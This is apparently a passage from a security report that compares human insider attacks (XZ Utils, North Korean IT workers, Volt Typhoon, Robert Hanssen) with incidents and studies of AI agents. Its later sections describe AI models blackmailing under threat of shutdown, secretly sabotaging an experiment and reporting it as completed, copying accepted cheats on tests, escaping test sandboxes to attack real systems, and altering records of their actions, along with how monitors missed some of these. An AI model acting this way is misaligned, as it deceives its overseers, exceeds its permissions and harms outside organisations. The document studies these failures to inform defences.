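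Either a threat to the model's continued operation or a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction could trigger such behaviour. The prospect of shutdown led to harm in this study instead of preventing it. The researchers had deliberately left no easy, ethical way out, so the results can't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. Still, given these results, an operator shouldn't assume that threatening a model with shutdown will make it behave better.

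Developers can change a model's dispositions far more directly than an employer can change a person's loyalties. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test for this behaviour. The remedy included training on stories in which AI characters behave well in similar situations and explain why. But a perfect score on a known test can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits, and that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better.

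Other models still misbehave in newer tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory where the model had reason to object to the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs between them. Many of those ten interfered openly, for example by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

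Open interference is a problem for whoever runs the laboratory, but it is much easier to correct than sabotage that looks like success. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using these numbers to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted those scenarios to particular models.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports tests of a version of Qwen in the blackmail scenario, with and without a statement that the scenario was a real deployment. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without the statement and in 8, 13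 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where the statement appeared. The statement had no clear effect, but telling a model that a situation is real doesn't ensure that it treats the situation as real.

### A way to object

Employers give staff a complaints procedure partly so that someone with a grievance has an alternative to sabotage. In one of the Gemini runs, that alternative had closed. According to the scenario's records, the model had objected twice, and the project leader had then restricted its right to post in the discussion. The model reasoned that openly cancelling the experiment would achieve nothing, because the team would restart it. It secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported it as successfully completed.

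The model admitted this only when the leader asked, before release, whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left anything out. The earlier request for a summary had not revealed it. These specific questions took little effort to ask, although a model that had already hidden its actions could also have lied.

Providing an acceptable way to report a problem can be very effective at preventing cheating. Ozer and Nti repeated their programming tasks with one extra sentence telling the models to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs, although five of them had cheated in 65% to 100% of their earlier runs.

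This was a later addition to the study, and the guidance also specified exactly what the models should do, so the permission to report may not explain all of the improvement. The result still suggests that much of the earlier cheating came from unclear priorities. Operators should clarify those first, because doing so is easier than using any threat.

But the guidance worked on models that could satisfy their instructions by reporting the conflict. An employee who searches the archive because she wants a fair hearing may stop once she gets one. A complaints procedure doesn't give a spy the file he wants, and a model whose aim conflicts with its operator's has no more reason than the spy to use the procedure.

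### When colleagues set a bad example

Colleagues can restrain an insider by noticing, objecting to or reporting what she does, but they can also teach her that nobody minds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by using a forbidden trick, but it was allowed to give up and report the fault.

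In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. If the record contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had been accepted, but punishing the agent responsible deterred only some of them. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised that agent cut copying only from 96% to 68%. The record may have shown agents how to pass the test as well as what behaviour was accepted, since every honest solution failed and the cheat passed.

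A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early enough. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so not every model behaves this way. Passing a faulty test is also very different from stealing a file. But the results undermine the common assumption that an employee or model that behaves well alone will behave at least as well around others.

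Vaid found that after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Operators may therefore reduce cheating more by starting a new agent and removing the bad example from its working material than by penalising the agent that set it.

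### When safety is nobody's job

Agents in a team can also neglect a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

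With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two other models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another kind of team.

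Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, so they found fewer dangerous failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to somebody else. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the recommender results less well.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anything in the project, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

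None of these agents was trying to cause harm, so the study can't show that a safety lead would stop a malicious one. It does show that adding agents may not add one that will intervene. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly notes that, in a real attack by a group of OpenAI agents that shared methods with each other, there is so far no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the rest.

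### Two approvals from one model

Many organisations require a second person to approve a dangerous action. The rule depends on the approver understanding the request, deciding independently and not wanting to help a thief. It also forces the thief to ask someone who may report her.

Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help to steal a file. If the company picks the requester and the approver at random, the chance that both are willing is about one in a million. A thief who approaches a random colleague would almost certainly pick someone unwilling. The approval rule protects less if the thief can choose a friend as her approver, or if busy colleagues sign without reading.

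Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has an aim that would lead it to steal the file. If the requester and the approver are both copies of this model, the chance that both have that aim is still about one in 1,000, so the second approval adds almost no protection against a fault they share. It can still catch an occasional mistake, or a requester that has followed malicious instructions in a document the approver hasn't read.

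Copies of a model behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a project at the same time, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a pricing game, agents that were supposed to compete began to collude almost immediately, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even after Anthropic stopped them from communicating privately. Two copies may therefore reach the same plan without conspiring.

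However, copies of a model can work against each other when their instructions differ. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They sabotaged each other's work and locked each other out. Most runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, which is better for the program but shows that opposing instructions don't guarantee lasting opposition.

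Vaid's results also support giving copies different roles. A reviewer running on the same model as the programmers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the model evidently recognised cheating when its job was to look for it. But 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, so a good reviewer didn't make the others more honest. The result also doesn't show that a copy would reject an action that served an aim it shared.

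Using a model from another developer should help, but only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute reports a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, chance alone would produce 33%. The agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies would most like to use as approvers.

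If an action could do irreversible damage, the second approver should therefore be a person with enough time and information to refuse it. If that is impractical and a model approves instead, the operator can measure its independence from the requesting model by giving both models the same harmful requests and counting how often the approver accepts what the requester proposed.

### What an operator can do with a model but not a person

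Models look harder to restrain than people in the comparison so far, but an operator can test a model in ways that an employer cannot test an employee. Lynch and colleagues put each model through the same situation 20 times and published all 240 transcripts. Vaid changed a single line in a record and counted how many agents behaved differently. An employer cannot repeat an employee's first day or learn how she would have acted if one email had been worded differently.

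An operator can replay an incident with a different model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a 2026 incident in which newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for the model originally involved. An agency that has caught a human spy can't put her successor through the same circumstances to see whether he would also spy.

An employer can only ask whether an employee thinks a rule applies to her, but researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a verdict scored 0.35. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and a score on one small model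 is far from a reliable lie detector.

These advantages are considerable, but they depend on testing the right thing. GPT-5.6 never chose a dishonest shortcut in the 200 dilemmas that Ozer and Nti described to it, but it cheated in 103 of 120 programming runs. Asking a model what it would do is a poor test of its behaviour, as an interview often is for a job applicant. Testing one copy can also miss problems that develop in groups. City St George's, a London university, reports research in which groups of models developed biases that were invisible below a certain group size.

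A reviewer should therefore ask for tests with the permissions, instructions and number of model copies the organisation plans to use, and for new tests whenever one of these changes. The results can justify giving a model more access or less.

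## Checking the analysis against patient human attackers

If the analysis is right, a patient attacker should outlast tedious defences, and one with legitimate access should be able to ignore many of them. Four well-documented attacks and a talk by a man whose job was to mount such attacks provide a rough check.

### An attacker's account

In January 2016, the head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit gave a public talk on how to keep his staff out of a network. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), he attributed the unit's success to persistence and to knowing a network better than its owners. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he said his staff would "poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in".

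Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* gives the chief's example of a security test in which 97 items pass and three obscure ones fail. His unit would look for those three. If an attacker checks one of the 100 items a day in random order, she finds her first flaw after about 25 days on average. Fixing two of the three flaws only doubles that time to about 50 days, while fixing all three leaves her with nothing to find.

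Patience also helps an intruder exploit brief openings. Joyce warned against opening a network for a weekend so that a supplier can repair a machine remotely. If this happens once a year, an intruder who checks on one random day has about a 1 in 180 chance of finding the network open, while one who checks every day is certain to find it.

Joyce said that his staff seldom needed flaws nobody else knew about, because owners left so many known ones unfixed. NSA testers sometimes reported problems to a network's owner and found the same ones two years later. He feared an independent record of network traffic and an administrator who read it. He also recommended restricting privileges and dividing networks into separate parts. None of his main recommendations relied on tedium to make his staff give up.

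The speaker was a serving spy chief and had reasons to be selective. Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, noticed that he left out one of the unit's most formidable techniques, and the published accounts of the talk give no figures for how often the unit failed.

Joyce later became the NSA's director of cybersecurity and began to recommend friction. SecurityWeek's *NSA’s Rob Joyce Explains ‘Sand and Friction’ Security Strategy* describes his plan to expose foreign hackers' tools and infrastructure so that they no longer got "free shots on goal". This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because he wanted failed attempts to deprive the attacker of something she would have to replace, whereas a tedious login procedure only takes up her time. The Volt Typhoon case offers some evidence on whether his strategy works against a state.

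### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free data compression package included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took it over. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless contribution in October 2021, could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and published a new version in March 2023. In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a *backdoor*, hidden code that would let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

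The attack was evidently meant to gain access to other people's computers, but it is unclear who was behind it. The Intercept (2024) could refer only to "whoever led the attack".

The project relied on its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to approve newcomers' changes, and a newcomer could gain more authority only by doing good work for a long time. While Jia Tan was doing that work, several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin was running the project unpaid in his spare time and had already said that he couldn't keep up. Jia Tan later became co-maintainer and no longer needed approval.

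A long trial period deters anyone who wants quick results, but it can't distinguish an honest volunteer from a patient attacker, because both do good work until it ends. It also costs a well-funded attacker little. If the operation took one programmer's full time at $150,000 a year, 28 months would have cost $350,000, a small part of the $10 million that RAND allowed for a standard state operation.

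The xz backdoor lasted less than five weeks. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed logins using too much computing time and some odd errors. He first suspected a fault in one Linux distribution's copy of the package, then found that the original was compromised. He was not checking the project for sabotage, and he might have missed a backdoor that ran a little faster.

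Luck helped, but so did releasing software in stages, which delayed the attack long enough for somebody to detect it and respond, as Schwartau's condition requires. By the time Freund raised the alarm, the backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and a test version of Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. Debian removed it the same day.

Another programmer had also proposed removing an unnecessary connection between XZ's code and another part of Linux. The backdoor depended on that connection, so the change would apparently have defeated the attack by accident. The developers accepted the change in early March, more than three weeks before anyone discovered the attack. Removing a route that an attacker could use can therefore work even when nobody suspects an attack.

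### North Korean workers: paid to be inside

The North Korean government earns money by having IT workers take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one such operation, which lasted several years. The operation used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million.

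The companies relied on identity checks when hiring and mailed each new employee a laptop at an address in the United States. According to HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*, they believed the workers lived at those addresses, but paid helpers kept the laptops there while the workers used them from abroad. Once hired, a worker had a company login and didn't need to break in.

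Like the archive employee, these workers draw a salary from their target. The operation took an average of roughly $50,000 from each company, so even a worker who stole nothing made money for the state.

But the workers are less persistent than they look. North Korea wants revenue and will take it from almost any employer, so a company that makes hiring more awkward may well persuade an applicant to try elsewhere, much like the car thief. This friction can protect one company, but it does little to stop the scheme as a whole.

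Prosecutors have mostly caught people who helped the North Korean IT workers. In July 2025, a judge ordered Christina Chapman to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans, and to forfeit $284,000 meant for them, Fortune (2025) reports. The two helpers in the $5 million scheme were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026). A Ukrainian who sold stolen identities that workers used at 40 US companies pleaded guilty in November 2025 and was sentenced to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

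Two more helpers were sentenced to 18 months each. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* counts these as the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. The sentences should make it harder to recruit more helpers, but they do much less to deter the workers abroad.

Every worker needed someone in the United States to look after a laptop, and one helper could serve many workers, so finding a single helper could expose dozens of jobs. Investigators had no such advantage in the XZ case. Finding workers this way took detective work more than luck, but it doesn't show that the employers' own checks were effective. Mandiant's median of 122 days for such workers suggests that they usually had access for months.

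### Volt Typhoon: waiting for a crisis

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state. In early 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that several American agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a future crisis or war. China denies hacking American infrastructure, according to CBS News.

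In some organisations the group had kept its access for at least five years. It did very little there, which is one reason the agencies doubted that ordinary spying was the aim. It also returned to the same organisations over several years to steal up-to-date login details, so changing the passwords would have shut it out only until it stole the new ones.

The victims relied on passwords to keep strangers out and on alarms to detect odd behaviour. But the group used valid accounts and ordinary administrative tools, so its activity looked much like that of the staff. In the threat model, the state behind the group became an insider by impersonating staff.

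Intruders had been inside the systems of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, for about ten months when the FBI called to alert it in November 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. The utility might have seemed too unimportant to attack, because it generates no power of its own and isn't part of the bulk electricity grid. Its manager, Nick Lawler, told the American Public Power Association that when the FBI said his utility was one of about 200 victims, he thought the call was a scam.

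A contractor had not finished installing a firewall fix, leaving the kind of neglected flaw Joyce said his staff looked for. The utility had installed new sensors only a month or two before the call. The sensors helped confirm where the intruders were going, but the FBI raised the alarm. Federal officials then wanted to keep watching, which left the network exposed for about another month.

Being small and unprofitable protects well against Herley's criminals, but the Littleton case shows that it is a poor defence against a state that wants to cause disruption. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told CBS News that if Littleton was a target then "every target is on the list". That goes too far, since one small utility can't show that the group is interested in every target.

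According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, the separation between Littleton's office network and the equipment that runs the utility did keep the intruders out of that equipment. This is hard to reconcile with Lawler's description of a "flat" network in which an administrator's login reached everything, though he may have meant only the office network. Littleton has since rebuilt its network to isolate the important parts from one another.

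The case also tests Joyce's later strategy. In early 2024 the US government disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group had used to hide its traffic. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that, according to security researchers at Black Lotus Labs, the group then relied more heavily on short-lived chains of other people's devices, which it could replace in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average. If defenders broke one chain per session, the group would lose less than 1% of its working time.

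The researchers have notified hundreds of victims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities are among those affected. The crackdown did not stop the group, but it may still have helped, because the group now puts considerable effort into concealment that it could have spent on breaking into more places.

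### Robert Hanssen: hardly anything to outlast

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly against Soviet intelligence, spied for Moscow at intervals from 1979 to 2001. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs called his treason "possibly the worst intelligence disaster" in American history. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least three of them.

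*A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003) attributes Robert Hanssen's spying to money, low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage. Over 22 years, he was active for only about nine. He stopped for more than four years after his wife caught him with a Soviet message in 1981. He stopped again in 1991, made one failed approach to Russian military intelligence in 1993, and resumed in 1999.

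The Inspector General found "essentially no deterrence" at the FBI throughout the period, although secrecy rules, records of computer use and the prospect of life in prison should have discouraged Hanssen. He never took a lie-detector test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and the FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years. Its computer system recorded his searches, including repeated ones for his own name, but nobody reviewed such records unless someone had already made an allegation.

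People around Robert Hanssen noticed many warning signs. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash to a supervisor in 1990, but the supervisor dismissed the report. Colleagues saw Hanssen mishandle secrets, and computer specialists found password-breaking software on his machine. No one connected these warnings or acted on them, so the detection rate stayed close to zero.

The expected-penalty calculation fits Hanssen fairly well. Moscow paid him at least $570,000 in cash, or about $60,000 for each active year. If he valued his liberty and career at $1 million, a 6% annual chance of losing them would have offset the money, though not the excitement he got from spying. He later said that if he had thought detection very likely, "I would never have done it". His behaviour partly supports this, although a convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer. He broke off his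 spying in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new hunt for spies was starting. The Inspector General found those events a more convincing explanation than the guilt Hanssen claimed.

Hanssen was not always careful, though. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had spied before. The Russians complained to the US government, and the FBI opened an investigation but did not identify him. Hanssen followed the investigation's progress on the FBI's own computers.

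The FBI never singled out Hanssen through its internal checks, and meanwhile spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Late in 2000 it received information that identified Hanssen, and it arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

### What patience and access each explain

The table separates the two ways in which defences failed. The entries about luck are judgements.

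| Case | Lost to patience | Lost to access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **XZ Utils** | The long trial period for contributors | Approval of each change | A developer looked into slow logins; largely luck |
| **North Korean workers** | Little, since a rejected applicant could try another company | Defences against outsiders, once the worker had a laptop and login | Investigators found American helpers; little luck |
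| **Volt Typhoon** | Delays in fixing flaws, and password changes | Login checks, once the group had valid accounts | Federal investigators told Littleton; luck for the utility |
| **Hanssen** | Hardly anything | Guarded buildings and secrecy rules | The FBI received information; luck as far as its internal checks were concerned |

Jia Tan and Volt Typhoon used patience to get access, then relied mostly on that access. Hanssen already had access and met so few obstacles that we can learn little from his case about whether he would have persisted against stronger defences. His case is much better evidence about legitimate access and unread records.

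These attackers also used their time differently from the attacker in the earlier calculations, who makes one attempt after another. Jia Tan spent 28 months on preparation that looked like honest work, then made what amounted to a single attempt. This kind of patience raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, instead of the number of attempts. If careful preparation raises p from 0.1% to 80%, the attacker's overall chance of success against a 5% detection rate rises from about 2% to about 99%, so an alarm that usually stops repeated weak attempts may be almost useless against a well-prepared attacker.

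A defence against such an attacker has to limit what she can do even after she has earned everyone's trust. A second independent reviewer for every XZ release might have helped, but only if the reviewer was not another of the fake accounts.

Circumstances can make a lucky discovery more likely. Thousands of programmers use Linux and can examine its code, so a discovery like Freund's was more likely there than in a company's private software. Littleton could not have arranged the FBI's call, but it could have installed its sensors a year earlier. A reviewer can give some credit for conditions that make discovery more likely, but shouldn't infer a detection rate from one lucky case.

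### The attackers who leave no case

All four cases came to light because somebody eventually found the attacker, and they became well known because the attackers were patient. We therefore can't use them to estimate how common patient attackers are or how often friction works.

Suppose 100 employees are tempted to steal a file. A tedious approval procedure puts off 90, and the other ten take the file. The company catches four of them and never finds out about the other six. Anyone who studies the four cases will see a procedure that failed every time, although it stopped 90% of potential thieves. If only ten employees had been tempted and the procedure had deterred none of them, the four case files could look the same.

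The known cases are also skewed because they leave out attackers who were never discovered. The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy" and was often reckless, so a more careful person in his job might never have been discovered. Discovery can also take decades. In 1988, an FBI team reviewing old allegations concluded that the bureau had been penetrated twice before 1964.

The same gap affects the newer cases. Black Lotus Labs warned that it had not seen all of Volt Typhoon's activity. The campaign's starting date is also uncertain. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates it from mid-2021, but the American agencies' evidence of five-year footholds points to 2019 or earlier. Littleton was the only hacked utility that would talk to CBS News. The XZ timeline likewise describes that attack only as the first serious *known* one of its kind on widely used open-source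 software.

Attackers know what made them stop, so they can fill in some of what the victims' records leave out. Joyce must have known which networks his unit failed to penetrate, though he had good reason not to name them. But Hanssen said that a meaningful financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than any other security measure. In July 2003, more than two years after his arrest, the FBI told the Inspector General that it would introduce one within a month.

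## Checking the analysis against the behaviour of AI models

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The misaligned model's column was the least certain in the earlier table of attackers, and it can now be compared with what current models did in these cases.

### What the agents did

All the tests measured hacking skill, so the testers asked the agents to break into something. They also switched off some of the safeguards that protect the versions customers use.

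In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Two of the three work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

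Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

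Anthropic replied that such permissive conditions don't represent any of its products, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. This is a good reason not to use the cases to estimate how often a customer's agent would attack someone. But a reviewer also wants to know what an agent might do when a safeguard is missing, and several were missing in these tests.

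### Three explanations

The agents may have attacked real systems because somebody had isolated the test environment badly, because a model pursued its assigned task too hard, or because a model had aims of its own. The law firm Lowenstein warns that the three disclosures involve different failures, and that treating them as the same will lead to the wrong remedy. The firm is right about the remedy, but more than one explanation can apply to the same incident.

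Anthropic's models reached real systems because the test was badly sealed, and in July the company thought this also explained most of the models' behaviour. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. One fictional target also shared its name with a real company. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

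In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

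In July, Anthropic took some comfort from an unreleased research model that had stopped attacking by itself once it concluded that its target was real. But the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic now blames two faults, both of which are ways of pursuing a task too hard. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

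OpenAI's agents also rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They were working on ExploitGym, the test based on 898 software flaws, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

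Most of these agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of further attacks added nothing to their scores. The true value of V in the condition pV > c was zero, but the agents didn't know that. A defender therefore can't assume that an agent will leave a system alone just because the system holds nothing the agent needs.

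Impossible tasks don't explain all of this behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others an agent behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Some of this persistence may come from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the process that scored it. The same model had not gone as far before this training, and neither did several released models. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its training tasks contributed to its real incidents. In a spring review, it had found problems in over 10% of the tasks it was using. But it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased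 reasoning.

### How friction fails without hostile intent

A model can defeat friction without any intent to harm, simply by continuing where a person would have stopped. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software service, but the sign-up procedure required things it didn't have. A human tester would probably have concluded that this was no longer part of the exercise. The model failed several times but kept looking for alternatives until it had an account. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

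OpenAI's experience also shows that closing one route may not stop agents that are allowed to continue. After agents caused an outage in early July, the security team blocked a route they had used, withdrew exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt system was ready, agents regained internet access and started exchanging messages again. The repair had not changed the tendency of new agents to look for a way round the system.

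A badly contained test can remove a barrier without any effort by the model. Anthropic's testers had switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is safe only if the test is properly contained. Because the internet connection was open, little remained to stop the models from reaching real organisations. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several.

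Detection was often slow. AISI's alarm went off three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, and staff then ended every run within an hour. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, 11 days after the messages resumed and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. Another OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know its significance. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, and it didn't find the January one until August. The two affected organisations it first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

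Some defences worked. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support its request, but a human maintainer refused it. Jia Tan eventually got past this kind of review in the XZ project by becoming a maintainer. AISI warns that in several cases the defences held only narrowly and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also misclassified the systems as simulated. It was therefore not an independent layer of defence.

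OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the July incident, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven might have achieved very little without the others' help, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents should still expect a few to attempt an attack.

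### What would point to an aim of its own

If a model had an aim of its own, that aim should persist when the task changes. The table lists the behaviour expected under each explanation. The entries are judgements, and a capable model with a hidden aim might imitate the behaviour in either of the other columns while it thought somebody was watching.

| Change or opportunity | Badly sealed test | Task pursued too hard | An aim of its own |
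|---|---|---|---|
| **The model learns that the target is real and off limits** | It stops | It may look for an excuse to continue | It stops only if continuing would endanger the aim |
| **A permitted solution becomes available** | It uses it | It usually uses it | It still works towards the other result |
| **The model gets an unrelated task** | Nothing carries over | It may cut corners again, for the new task | It works towards the same hidden result |
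| **The model can hide what it did** | It has no reason to | It hides cheating from whoever scores the task | It hides the aim from its operator, even if its score suffers |

The incidents mostly look like agents pursuing a task too hard. In its four cases, Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between agents.

The OpenAI case is less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some researched how to alter the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A model with a hidden aim might also sacrifice its own task or falsify records, but these agents were looking for a way to cheat that would work for all of them, and they were trying to deceive a scorer. The altered records could still have misled a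 security team that relied on them.

The boundary between the last two explanations isn't sharp either. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat pursued high scores in many settings, an aim its developers would not normally want. But pursuing high scores isn't the same as planning to act against the developers, and a developer can reduce it by fixing the training tasks.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't establish what they would do to a real company. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers. This is a reason to distrust its explanations,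 but only weak evidence that it has a lasting aim.

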